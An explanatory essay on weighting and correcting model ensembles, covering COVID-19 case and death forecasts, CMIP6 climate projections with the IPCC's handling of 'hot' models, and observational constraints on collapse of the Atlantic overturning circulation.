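Many models had no earlier signal of a turn, so they extended the recent trend. If cases are level and then start to grow by 50% a week, a forecast of no change is too low by a factor of five after four weeks. Near a peak, extending the trend gives forecasts that are too high. Lopez and colleagues found that forecasts of a clear increase were most common for weeks at the peak, when growth was about to end. Death forecasters had an advantage because reported cases turn before deaths do, and nearly all the death models used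 case data.

### Weights from the last twelve weeks

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested whether skill-weighting could do better than the plain median. Each week they scored every model relative to the baseline over the previous 12 weeks and kept the best ten. A model with relative score $s_m$ then received the weight

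$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta s_m}}{\sum_k e^{-\theta s_k}}$$

where the sum runs over the ten models. The parameter $\theta$ sets how strongly the weights favour good scores. At $\theta = 0$ all ten count equally, and at $\theta = 5$ a model that scored 0.7 gets about 4.5 times the weight of one that scored 1.0. Ray and colleagues chose $\theta$ afresh each week as the value that would have given the best ensemble forecasts over the same window. They used the weights to form a weighted median or a weighted mean at each quantile level.

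Weighting improved forecasts of both cases and deaths during the method's development, up to April 2021. In a test on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022, with the settings fixed, the weighted median beat the plain median for deaths in nearly every week. It gave more weight to a few models that were consistently good, and in November 2021 the Hub made it the official method for deaths. For cases, weighting made the average score worse.

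The weighted ensemble's case forecasts went wrong in the Delta and Omicron waves, when it increased the weight of the best recent model just as that model's accuracy collapsed. Until June 2021 the ensemble had relied on LNQ-ens1, a strong model that then stopped submitting forecasts, and much of the weight moved to Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to wane, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. In January 2022, JHUAPL-Bucky was one of the few models to predict the rise of Omicron, but it then overshot near the peak.

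Ray and colleagues also examined forecasts made one week before 159 local peaks in cases. The weighted ensembles did better than the plain median for the peak week, but their errors in the following weeks were much larger. The best weights for each week, calculated in hindsight, had little relation to the previous week's best weights, so recent skill was a poor guide to which case model to trust next.

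Limiting any one model to 20–30% of the weight greatly improved the case forecasts, mostly around peaks, and hardly affected the death forecasts. Ray and colleagues tried this limit after seeing the results, so this evidence is weaker than their main test. The Hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022. In Europe, weighting did worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths. But many teams there covered only a few countries, so using only the top ten models often left very few forecasts to combine for a country.

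### What a calm record rewards

Scores from a quiet period can count against a model that predicts a surge. During such a period, a model that projects little change with narrow intervals scores well. A model that allows for a new wave has to use wider intervals or raise false alarms, and both worsen its score.

Suppose the steady model scores 0.6 in a calm week and 1.5 in a surge week, while the alarm-prone model scores 1.2 and 0.5, where lower is better. If each week counts equally in a 12-week window, the steady model keeps the larger weight until five of the weeks are surge weeks. With the actual scores, the weights shift faster, because errors are larger when cases are high and so count for more. But a four-week-ahead forecast can't be scored until four weeks have passed, which delays the shift.

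This part of the argument has less direct support than the failure near peaks. The weights that would have worked best in hindsight shifted heavily to Karlen-pypm and JHUAPL-Bucky at the start of their waves, which is consistent with the argument. But Ray and colleagues did not separately compare weights learned in calm weeks with weights learned in turbulent ones.

Removing unusual forecasts before combining them could do the same damage. Ray and colleagues show forecasts of exponential growth in Florida and Texas that never came true but look much like the few forecasts that were right about Omicron. An automatic outlier filter could have removed both kinds.

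### Three influenza seasons

*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same weighting formula on FluSight forecasts of influenza hospital admissions, with the 30% limit and windows of two, four or six weeks. The table gives each weighted ensemble's score for national forecasts, divided by the plain median's score. Values below 1 mean that weighting helped.

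| Weighted ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A weighted version performed best in each of the three seasons, but not the same one every time. The six-week median seemed dependable until it did worse than the plain median in 2024–25, a season with several peaks and rapid changes. Frutos and colleagues suggest that shorter windows may suit such seasons because the weights can adjust faster. They conclude that the plain median may remain the better choice until one weighted version performs well consistently.

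The state-level results are more favourable to weighting. Both versions with a two-week window beat the plain median in all three seasons, by 2–13%, and their 95% intervals covered closer to 95% of outcomes. Some of this could be luck, since there were six versions and only three seasons.

The influenza results also somewhat weaken the concern about calm periods. While national admissions were rising in 2023–24 and 2024–25, each season's best weighted ensemble forecast more admissions than the plain median and was closer to the actual number. But Frutos and colleagues chose those ensembles after the season, when they knew which had scored best, whereas a health agency would have had to choose one in advance.

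Ray and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to let the weights depend on the current trend, so that a model gets more weight in phases like those in which it has done well. That requires a record of the same models over several waves, but teams keep changing their models. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that its model, Influpaint, ranked 24th of 27 on the weighted interval score in 2023–24. After its developers refined the algorithm and the training data, it ranked first of 36 the next season, when weights based on its earlier record would have favoured almost every other model over it.

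## Weighting climate models by skill: the models that warm too fast

Climate scientists can't score a projection for 2100 in time to use the result, whereas COVID-19 forecasters could score theirs within weeks. Those who weight climate models by skill therefore have to judge them on how well they simulate past climate, and assume that the models that did better will also be better at projecting the future. The most prominent case came in 2021, when the IPCC discounted a group of models that warmed too fast.

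Those models belonged to CMIP6, the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. In each phase, research centres run their models under the same scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions and publish the output in a common format. The IPCC's latest full assessment relied on the CMIP6 models.

### A collection that nobody designed

Any centre with enough computing power can take part in CMIP, so climate scientists call its set of models an "ensemble of opportunity". Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, in *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, count more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes. Some institutes submit several versions of one model, for example one with a fine grid and one with a coarse grid. A plain average gives each version as much weight as a model that another centre built from scratch.

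Centres also borrow from one another. CESM2 and E3SM from the United States, CanESM5 from Canada, HadGEM3 from Britain and NorESM2 from Norway all use the same scheme for calculating how radiation passes through clouds. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) describes a study that counted the components models share. Sharing even one identical component (atmosphere, ocean, land or sea ice) made two models' results measurably more alike.

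Some of this sharing is harmless. Where observations have established how a process works, every model should represent it the same way. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that independence between models is useful only for processes that observations have not established.

Removing closely related models from an ensemble helps only a little. Pennell and Reichler found that 24 models from an earlier CMIP phase were equivalent to about eight independent ones. When they took out six models that had close relatives in the set, the effective number rose by less than 10%. They estimated that a 25th model would have added only 1–1.5% to the information in the ensemble, whereas an independent one would have added about 4%. They suspect that much of the similarity arises because modelers use similar resolutions, numerical methods and approximations.

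### Weights for performance and independence

A common remedy is to give each model a weight that rises with its accuracy and falls with its resemblance to other models. Reto Knutti and colleagues published the best-known version in 2017, and Lukas Brunner and colleagues developed it further in 2020. Model $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i \propto \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

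where $D_i$ is the model's distance from the observations, $S_{ij}$ is its distance from model $j$, and $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$ are two widths that the forecaster has to choose. Dividing each weight by the total makes them sum to one.

To calculate $D_i$, the forecaster picks several diagnostics, such as maps of average temperature or air pressure over recent decades, and for each one takes the root-mean-square difference between the model's map and the observed one. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, by Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, describes Brunner's version, which uses five diagnostics. Each distance is divided by its median across all models, to make degrees and units of pressure comparable, and the results are added. The distance $S_{ij}$ comes from the same kind of calculation, with a second model in place of the observations.

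The denominator reduces the weight of models that resemble others. An exact copy of model $i$ is at distance 0 and adds 1 to the denominator, so the model and its copy each get half the weight of an equally accurate model that resembles no other. A model at distance $\sigma_S$ adds 0.37, and a very different one adds almost nothing. The width $\sigma_S$ therefore sets how alike two models must be before they count as partial copies. Repeated runs of one model can guide the choice of $\sigma_S$, since they should count as near-duplicates under any sensible value.

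The other width, $\sigma_D$, sets how quickly a model's weight falls as its distance from the observations grows. Suppose the median model is at distance 1 and another is 20% closer to the observations. With $\sigma_D = 1$, the closer model gets 1.4 times the median model's weight, and with $\sigma_D = 0.5$ it gets 4.2 times as much. Changing $\sigma_D$ doesn't change the ranking of the models by accuracy, but a small $\sigma_D$ puts nearly all the weight on a few models.

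Brunner and colleagues set $\sigma_D$ with a leave-one-out test. They treated each model in turn as reality, weighted the others by their distance from it, and checked whether that model's future fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the weighted forecast. They chose the smallest $\sigma_D$ for which more than 80% of the models passed.

Grusdt and colleagues show that without the independence term, duplicating a model increases its total weight even though the copies add no new information. They combined one model with a growing number of copies of a second, equally accurate model. With ten copies, the first model's weight fell from one half to one eleventh.

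### Bayesian model averaging with a widened error

Bayesian model averaging puts a probability curve around each model's prediction and takes a weighted average of the curves. The weights can come from Bayes' theorem. Each model starts with the same probability of being a reasonable description of the climate, and the observations raise or lower that probability. A model's weight is then proportional to how probable the observations would be if that model were right.

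In *Accounting for skill in trend, variability, and autocorrelation facilitates better multi-model projections*, Olson, An and colleagues (2018) split each model's record and the observed record into a long-term trend and year-to-year fluctuations. One weight measures how well the model's trend fits the observed trend, after allowing for model error and natural variability. A second measures how well the model's fluctuations match the observed ones in size and in how strongly each year resembles the one before. The model's final weight is the product of the two, which treats skill at trends and skill at fluctuations as unrelated. Olson and colleagues found only weak relations between these skills in their data.

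The forecast for a future change $\Delta$ is the weighted mixture

$$p(\Delta) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(\Delta)$$

where the curve $p_i$ has its centre at model $i$'s own projection. Its width allows for natural variability and for model error, which Olson and colleagues estimate from the differences between each model and its nearest neighbour in the ensemble. They multiply this error by a factor $f$, and adjust $f$ until the 90% intervals contain the stand-in for reality about 90% of the time in leave-one-out tests. They chose not to fit $f$ to past observations, because modellers had already adjusted their models to match those observations and the errors would have looked too small. Across their experiments, $f$ came out between 0.75 and 3.75. At the upper end, the differences between neighbouring models had understated the error almost fourfold.

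Scoring the fluctuations helped in several of these tests. For summer maximum temperatures in Korea, with 29 models, it narrowed the average 90% interval from 4.3 to 3.2°C and reduced the average error from 1.01 to 0.88°C. Olson and colleagues then used real Korean observations to project warming by 2081–2100 under high emissions. Scoring the fluctuations raised the mean projection from 4.9 to 5.6°C, so skill-weighting does not always lower projected warming.

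Some climate scientists use the name Bayesian model averaging for a different procedure. They search for sets of weights that make the models' average match the observations, and they keep many such sets to represent the uncertainty in the weights. Grusdt and colleagues found that this handles copies of a model automatically, because one copy's weight can rise only if the other's falls. The drawback for threshold events is that an average of several models is less extreme than its most extreme member. With 38 CMIP6 models, before any data had influenced the weights, the 90% range of the individual projections was on average 1.36 times as wide as the range of the weighted averages.

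The variance formula for the starting weights that Grusdt and colleagues recommend implies that averaging shrinks the standard deviation by a similar factor, $\sqrt{2}$. If both distributions were normal, a threshold two standard deviations above the centre would have a probability of 2.3% among the individual models and 0.2% among the weighted averages. Averaging alone would make the crossing look ten times rarer. Treating every possible set of weights as equally likely, another natural choice, shrinks the standard deviation to about a sixth. Grusdt and colleagues therefore advise publishing the projection with the starting weights alongside the final one, so that readers can tell how much of the narrowing comes from the data.

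### The hot models and the IPCC

CMIP6 models disagree about future warming mainly because they differ in climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The IPCC's 2021 report put sensitivity at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C. That estimate drew on the physics of individual processes, the warming measured so far and climates of the distant past, and deliberately left out the climate models' own sensitivities.

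Several CMIP6 models were well above the range. CESM2, E3SM, CanESM5 and HadGEM3 all had sensitivities of more than 5°C. They share a radiation scheme, but NorESM2 uses the same scheme and has a sensitivity of about 2.5°C, so the scheme alone cannot explain the excess.

In earlier assessments, the IPCC mostly weighted all models equally, a practice known as model democracy. In 2021 it combined the models with observed warming and its own estimate of climate sensitivity, partly by running simple climate models adjusted to fit that estimate. This discounted the hot models in projections of global temperature. In one set of 16 CMIP6 models, the unweighted average warming by the end of the century is about 5.5°C under the highest-emissions scenario. Methods that discount the hot models lower this average to below 5°C and cut the spread almost by half.

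Scientists could have learned little of this from the models' record on past global temperature. Grusdt and colleagues weighted 38 models by how well their sensitivity agreed with independent estimates, then compared the weighted average with global temperatures from 1950 to 2014. Its typical error was 0.580°C, against 0.582°C with equal weights. Sensitivity had too little influence on the warming up to 2014 for the cooler models to match the record noticeably better. Other features of the past climate were more informative. Katzenberger and colleagues report that Brunner's weights also lowered the projected warming, because some of the hottest models scored poorly on those features.

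Some researchers simply drop every model whose climate sensitivity is outside the likely range, which is risky for anyone interested in extreme warming. Because "likely" can mean a probability as low as 66%, the true sensitivity has up to a one-in-three chance of lying outside that range. Dropping the models above 4°C gives zero weight to the sensitivities at which very high warming is most probable. Bayesian model averaging can keep those models at a reduced weight.

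### Other variables and wrong weights

A model that gets global temperature right can still get rainfall wrong. In *Does discounting 'hot' climate models improve the predictive skill of climate model ensembles?* (2024), McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu tested the IPCC's weighting on quantities other than global temperature. The weights improved predictions of global average rainfall and reduced errors in regional temperature over most of the world, but the improvement for regional rainfall was patchy. The researchers warn that weights chosen for one variable can bias projections of another.

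Choosing a subset of models, which gives the rest a weight of zero, has also produced mixed results. Katzenberger and colleagues cite studies in which well-chosen subsets reduced the error of the average by 10–20% for air temperature and about 12% for rainfall. But Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset predicted significantly better than the whole ensemble. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a study in which models chosen for accuracy, without regard to dependence, could produce a worse average than models chosen at random.

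The same study found that choosing models by their errors in average temperature continued to help in tests on the 21st century, but choosing them by their errors in the temperature trend helped only within the period used for the choice. This weakens the case for discounting hot models only because they warmed too fast in the past. It matters less for the IPCC's approach, which also relied on outside evidence about sensitivity.

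Past skill can mislead because modellers tune their models to the same observations that others later use to score them. A model can also score well because two of its errors cancel. Katzenberger and colleagues give the example of CMIP6 models in which errors in cloud amount offset errors in cloud water content, so the models simulated the clouds' effect on radiation better than they simulated either property. These errors may not keep cancelling in a warmer climate.

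Unreliable scores are a reason to stay close to equal weights, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two models have independent errors with variances 1 and 2.

| Weights on the better and the worse model | Error variance of the average |
| --- | --- |
| Ideal: 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Equal: 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Ideal weights, given to the wrong models: 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.00 |

Ranking the models correctly reduces the variance by 0.08, and ranking them wrongly increases it by 0.25, so the forecaster has to be right three times out of four to break even. Andreas Weigel and colleagues made the general argument in 2010 that weights which misjudge the models' relative skill can lose more than ideal weights would gain. Any error the two models share adds the same amount in all three rows, because the weights sum to one.

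### Five models and a threshold none of them crosses

Suppose five models project warming of 2.1, 2.4, 2.8, 3.1 and 3.6°C, and the threshold is 4°C. A weighted count estimates the probability of crossing the threshold by adding up the weights of the models that cross it. None does, so the estimate is zero whatever the weights are. The weighted average cannot reach the threshold either, because with non-negative weights that sum to one, it cannot exceed the warmest model's 3.6°C.

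Defenders of weighting can reply that forecasters don't have to rely on counting the models that exceed the threshold, because the error curves in Bayesian model averaging extend past it. The table gives the probability of exceeding 4°C for normal error curves of different widths. The cool-leaning weights are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, from the coolest model to the warmest, and the warm-leaning weights reverse that order.

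| Standard deviation of each model's error | Cool-leaning weights | Equal weights | Warm-leaning weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (counting only) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25°C | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.5°C | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| 1°C | 8.5% | 15% | 21% |

The reply works, but it makes the probability depend more on the error term than on the weights. With equal weights, widening the curves from 0.25 to 1°C raises the probability thirteenfold, while reversing the weights changes it by a factor of 2.5 to 7. A forecaster who spends months on the weights and sets the width by convention is therefore neglecting the choice that affects the probability more.

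Regression is the other way to get a forecast warmer than the warmest model's. Climate scientists look for an observational constraint, usually called an emergent constraint, which is a relation across the models between something measurable today and the future change. In the example, suppose the five models simulated recent warming of 0.15, 0.17, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.26°C per decade, in the same order as before. A straight line fitted to the five points gives about 1.4°C more future warming for every extra 0.1°C per decade of recent warming. If the measured rate were 0.30°C per decade, the line would give 4.2°C of future warming, which is above the threshold and every model's projection.

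The regression can do this because it uses negative weights. Its forecast is also a weighted sum of the five projections, but the weights at 0.30°C per decade are about −0.48, −0.21, 0.20, 0.47 and 1.01. They sum to one (apart from rounding), so a constant error shared by the projections passes unchanged into the forecast unless the measurement reveals it. Here the measurement does reveal something about it, because it lies outside the range the models simulated.

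Katzenberger and colleagues describe a version that uses several measurements to project ozone over Antarctica. It did better than the unweighted average in tests with models standing in for reality, but they caution that such constraints can be overconfident and can reflect quirks of the models. The slope of the line comes entirely from the models, so if they all lack a process that sets in only at higher temperatures, the line will be wrong at the temperatures the forecaster needs it for.

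### Why leave-one-out tests miss a shared error

The width of the error term therefore matters a great deal, and both methods above use leave-one-out tests to set a width. As before, model $i$'s projection is $x_i = y + b + e_i$, the truth plus the shared error and the model's own. When model $k$ stands in for reality, the average of the others misses it by

$$\bar{x}_{-k} - x_k = \bar{e}_{-k} - e_k$$

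where the bar and the subscript $-k$ mean the average over all models except $k$. The shared error is in both terms on the left and cancels, so the test gives the same result whether $b$ is zero or enormous. In a real forecast, $b$ does not cancel, because the real climate does not contain it.

In the earlier example, the members' spread and the unknown shared error both have a standard deviation of 1. With many models and normal distributions, an interval of 1.64 on either side of the models' average contains the model standing in for reality 90% of the time, so it passes the test. But it contains the real outcome only 76% of the time. The real outcome has a 12% chance of exceeding the top of the interval, compared with the 5% implied by the test.

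Abramowitz and colleagues therefore call success in such tests a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for skill in the real world. They also warn that near-copies make the test too easy. If the model standing in for the real world has a close relative in the ensemble, the method will give that relative most of the weight and seem very accurate. Removing obvious duplicates beforehand fixes that problem, but it leaves the errors that all the remaining models share.

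Olson and colleagues ran the same experiment twice, first with models standing in for reality and then with actual observations. They weighted 13 models on data from 1880–1945 and predicted how a temperature index linked to the Atlantic overturning circulation would change by 1965–2004. The average error was 0.23°C when a model stood in for reality and about 0.42°C against the observations. A shared error would produce such a gap, but so could bad luck, since there is only one real outcome to test against. Scoring the fluctuations brought at most a trivial improvement in either version.

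Testing against observations not used to set the weights can expose an error the models share, but climate scientists have few such observations. Abramowitz and colleagues note that for most purposes the good records cover 60 years or less, and that changes over that period may be a poor guide to the far larger changes ahead. Widening the error term beyond what the leave-one-out test requires therefore depends on judgement or on evidence from outside the ensemble. For global temperature, the IPCC's independent estimate of climate sensitivity provided such evidence.

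## Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation

The IPCC could correct the models' projections of global warming because it had an independent estimate of climate sensitivity. Forecasters have no such estimate for the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries heat towards Europe. Continuous measurements began only in 2004, and nobody has observed a collapse. Many oceanographers suspect that climate models share errors that make the circulation too stable. If so, the lack of collapses in the models is weak evidence that the real circulation will not collapse.

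### How salt sustains the circulation

Warm, salty water flows north near the surface of the Atlantic. In the far north it loses heat to the air, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. Oceanographers measure this flow in sverdrups (Sv), where 1 Sv is a million cubic metres per second. RAPID, an array of instruments across the Atlantic at 26°N, has recorded an average of about 17 Sv.

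The circulation partly sustains itself, because the salt it brings north helps the water there to sink. If the flow slows, less salt arrives, the northern water becomes fresher and lighter, less of it sinks, and the flow slows further. *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* calls this the salt-advection feedback. In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel studied such a feedback with a simple model. As Carbon Brief explains, the model's circulation had two stable states, and enough fresh water pushed it from the stronger state into the weaker one. Restoring the original conditions did not return it to the stronger state.

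*Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) describes a second feedback, which acts where the water sinks. Rain and snow add more fresh water to the northern seas than evaporation removes, and deep mixing in winter carries the excess down. When the mixing weakens, the fresh water stays on top as a light layer, which weakens the mixing further.

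### Weakening, collapse and tipping

Weakening means the flow declines, and collapse means only a remnant of it is left. Tipping means feedbacks keep the decline going even if the warming stops. The circulation can collapse without tipping, by declining in step with the warming until little remains. It can also tip many decades before it collapses.

Researchers use different thresholds for collapse. The climate scientist David Armstrong McKay writes in climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* that they generally mean a flow 80% below its recent level. Drijfhout and colleagues define the northern circulation as shut down when, at 26°N, the flow measured at the depth where it peaked in the 20th century is below 6 Sv and the net northward flow beneath the well-mixed surface layer is below 2.5 Sv.

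*Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (2025) defines collapse as the flow stopping or reversing. By that definition, the circulation does not collapse in the CMIP6 models it examines, even under extreme greenhouse gas levels and freshwater input, but levels off at a weaker strength. A remnant of 4 Sv could therefore count as a continuing circulation in this study and as a shutdown in one with a looser definition.

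The remaining circulation would make little difference to Europe. In the shutdowns that Drijfhout and colleagues describe, the ocean north of 45°N releases less than 20% of the heat it releases to the air today.

### Why the models may be too stable

Earlier IPCC reports called an abrupt collapse before 2100 very unlikely (a probability below 10%) because no projection showed one. The absence of collapses in a few effectively independent models cannot support a probability that low without other evidence. The 2021 report gave only "medium confidence" that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100. *Weak 21st-century AMOC response to Greenland meltwater in a strongly eddying ocean* (2026) attributes that caution mainly to model errors that affect the circulation's stability and to the models' omission of Greenland meltwater.

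In 2011, the climate scientist Paul Valdes argued that modellers had hardly tested their models against the abrupt changes of the distant past, and that the models might be too stable to produce such changes. One plausible reason is that if a model's Atlantic circulation collapsed in a test run of today's climate, its developers would assume the model was broken and adjust it until the collapse went away. The 2021 IPCC report mentioned "tuning towards stability".

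The evidence from the past is less clear than it seemed in 2011. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) summarises the views of 61 experts from 11 countries who met in June 2026 to discuss whether the circulation could collapse. They broadly agreed that the evidence for total collapses during the last ice age's final stages is weaker than scientists once thought. They also agreed that the circulation almost certainly changed in strength and structure at those times. Modellers therefore still have to explain abrupt changes, but perhaps not complete shutdowns.

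The most specific criticism of the models concerns fresh water at the southern end of the Atlantic. If the overturning carries fresh water out of the basin, a slowdown leaves more of it behind, which weakens the circulation further. If the overturning carries fresh water in, a slowdown makes the Atlantic saltier, which helps the circulation recover. Many models err towards the second case. In 2017 Wei Liu and colleagues corrected this bias in one comprehensive climate model, and its circulation eventually collapsed after an abrupt forcing. Bonan, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Observational constraints imply limited future Atlantic meridional overturning circulation weakening*, point out that the collapse came a few centuries after the forcing, so the result did not suggest a collapse this century. In 2024 René van Westen and Henk Dijkstra reported that the bias persists in newer models.

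The missing meltwater seems to matter less, at least before 2100. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2026) describes four model runs with meltwater and four without, under high emissions. The meltwater reached 0.09 Sv by 2100 and more than 0.3 Sv by 2300. According to ICCI's *Greenland Meltwater Increases Future AMOC Weakening* (2026), a summary by a network of ice researchers, the meltwater had a relatively small effect before 2100 but increased the weakening by up to 40% by 2300. An older comparison of several models also found meltwater less important than the other effects of warming. Some finer-grid experiments suggest a larger effect because they resolve eddies, swirling currents that most climate models are too coarse to simulate.

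Some shared errors may make the circulation look less stable than it is. Drijfhout and colleagues note that the models also seem too sensitive to aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution. The models may therefore exaggerate how much the circulation weakens as the air gets cleaner. The argument for a bias towards stability is good, particularly on fresh water, but Drijfhout and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain whether the errors together make a shutdown look too unlikely or too likely.

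### Runs extended past 2100

Most centres stop their simulations at 2100, although a shutdown takes 50 to 100 years to unfold. A model could therefore be heading towards a shutdown that its published run ends too early to show. Drijfhout and colleagues examined the ten CMIP6 models with runs that continue to 2300 or 2500.

Under high emissions, the northern circulation shut down in all nine models with extended runs, falling from 14–26 Sv in the late 20th century to 1–6 Sv. Under low emissions, it shut down in two of nine. In one of those two, MRI-ESM2-0, the circulation declined almost identically under high and low emissions, which suggests it had passed a tipping point before the scenarios diverged enough to affect it.

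In each shutdown, deep winter mixing had already collapsed around the middle of the 21st century. On average, mixing declined about 30 years before the circulation did. Warmer air seems to have started the process by drawing less heat from the sea, and the loss of salt then caused most of the decline.

Only two models had extended runs under intermediate emissions. One was run 14 times from slightly different starting points, and the circulation shut down in two runs and recovered in the other 12. None of the other model's five runs ended in a shutdown. Chance fluctuations can therefore decide the outcome near a tipping point, so one run per model is a poor measure of how likely a shutdown is in that model.

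To include models whose runs stop at 2100, Drijfhout and colleagues looked for a level of flow that signals a later shutdown. In every extended run where the flow fell below about 10 Sv by 2100, the circulation later shut down. They applied this threshold to the shorter runs and combined the results with those from the extended runs.

| Emissions | Share of models that shut down or seem on course to |
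| --- | --- |
| High | 70% |
| Intermediate | 37% |
| Low | 25% |

The paper's closing paragraph originally gave 67%, 30% and 21%. *Corrigendum* (Drijfhout, 2025) replaced these with the figures in the table, which the results section had already given.

For high emissions, the paper reports that the overturning fell below 10 Sv in 57% of the models without extended runs. The percentages are consistent with 12 of 21 such models, which together with all nine extended models make 21 of 30, or 70%. More than half of the shutdowns in the 70% figure are therefore inferred from the 10 Sv threshold. The figure may be too low, because in three of the nine extended models the overturning stayed above 10 Sv until 2100 and still shut down. The high-emission runs also can't show that a model above the threshold is safe, because the overturning shut down in every extended model. The evidence that it survives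 in some models comes from the lower-emission scenarios, which have few extended runs.

A share of models would equal a probability only if the models were a fair sample of how the real ocean might behave. Armstrong McKay objects that the models all lack processes that matter for tipping. The sample is also small. If 30 related models carry as much information as about eight independent ones, as Pennell and Reichler estimated for an earlier collection, the 37% has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Each share also assumes one emissions path and counts models whose circulation declined in step with warming along with any whose circulation tipped.

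The shares still give some reason for concern. Drijfhout and colleagues argue that the IPCC should stop treating a shutdown as a low-likelihood event, which seems right for the longer period. Simulations that ended in 2100 showed no collapse partly because they stopped there.

### Correcting the models by overturning depth

The models also project different amounts of weakening this century. Weighting them by how well they reproduce the circulation's past behavior is difficult because that behavior is uncertain. McCarthy and Caesar (2023), in *Can we trust projections of AMOC weakening based on climate models*, found that models and observation-based records of the 20th century differ on the size of the trend and often on its direction. Two groups have instead applied observational constraints to largely the same CMIP6 models and reached very different estimates of the weakening.

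Bonan and colleagues started from a physical relation. The strength of the circulation, $\psi$, is approximately

$$\psi = \frac{g}{2\rho_0 f_0}\,\Delta\rho\,H^2$$

where $\Delta\rho$ is the difference in density between the northern and the tropical Atlantic, and $H$ is the depth of the overturning. The other symbols are constants for gravity, the density of seawater and the Earth's rotation. Because the depth enters as a square, a circulation that becomes 10% shallower loses about 19% of its flow.

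In 18 models, changes in depth accounted for 61–74% of the variation in weakening, depending on the emissions scenario. Changes in the density difference accounted for much less. A model with a strong circulation today usually has a deep one, and its northern Atlantic is weakly stratified, meaning that density increases slowly with depth. Surface warming can then reach far down and make the overturning much shallower. In a model with a weaker circulation, strong stratification keeps the changes near the surface.

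Bonan and colleagues therefore regressed each model's future weakening on its present strength, and used the fit to estimate the real ocean's weakening. They took its present strength to be 15.3 Sv, from ECCO, an ocean simulation adjusted to fit observations. Models with stronger circulations than this had exaggerated the weakening, so the correction lowered the estimate from the models' average of 8 Sv (standard deviation 3) to 4 Sv (standard deviation 1.5). Using RAPID's higher figure of 16.7 Sv for the present strength gave a weakening of 5 Sv (standard deviation 2). Bonan and colleagues expect the circulation to weaken by 18–43% by the end of the century, whatever the emissions.

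Choosing between two reasonable measurements changes the centre of this forecast little but its tail a great deal. Assuming normal distributions, the chance of losing more than 9 Sv is about 37% before the correction, 0.04% with the ECCO figure and 2.3% with RAPID's. Bonan and colleagues claim only that the chance is below 5%, which is more cautious than either corrected figure.

### Correcting the models by surface salinity

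*Observational constraints project a ~50% AMOC weakening* (Portmann, 2026) corrected model projections using many measurements of the sea surface instead of one measure of the circulation. According to ScienceBlog, it used 19 variables, including temperatures and salinities in nine ocean regions. The uncorrected models gave a weakening of 32 ± 37% (90% probability range) by 2100 under intermediate emissions, and the correction changed this to 51 ± 8%.

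With so many variables and so few models, ordinary regression can fit accidents of the sample. Ridge regression limits this by penalising large coefficients. If $y_i$ is the weakening in model $i$ and $x_{ij}$ is its value for variable $j$, the method chooses the coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the coefficients towards zero. When several variables carry similar information, the method tends to spread the effect across them, whereas ordinary regression may give one a very large positive coefficient and another a very large negative one. Putting the observed values into the fitted equation gives the corrected forecast.

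Swingedouw's team compared an average of models weighted by skill, a random forest (a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees), ordinary linear regression and ridge regression (Swingedouw, 2025, slides about the study). Ridge regression had the lowest error in leave-one-out tests. This is useful evidence for correcting the models rather than reweighting them, although such tests cannot detect an error that all the models share.

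Most of the correction came from surface salinity in the South Atlantic. Science News' *The outlook for a climate-regulating ocean current is…not good* explains that models with saltier water there tend to project a weaker future circulation. The observations moved the forecast towards more weakening, so the water there is presumably too fresh in the models on average. The past strength of the circulation, on which Bonan and colleagues based their correction, hardly affected Portmann's result.

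### Why the two corrections disagree

Part of the gap comes from how each group reports its result. Portmann's estimate is for the flow at 26°N in 2091–2100. Bonan and colleagues measured the circulation where it is strongest and averaged over 2071–2100, which includes earlier years with less weakening. Their range is also closer to a one-standard-deviation range than to a 90% range. Their 90% range using the RAPID measurement would be about 10–50%, which overlaps with Portmann's 43–59%.

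Studies still disagree about which present-day model error to use when correcting projections. Bonan and colleagues correct for circulations that are too strong and too deep, which reduces the projected weakening. Portmann corrects mainly for salinity, which increases it. Both errors can be real, since a model's circulation may be too strong today and also too resistant to change.

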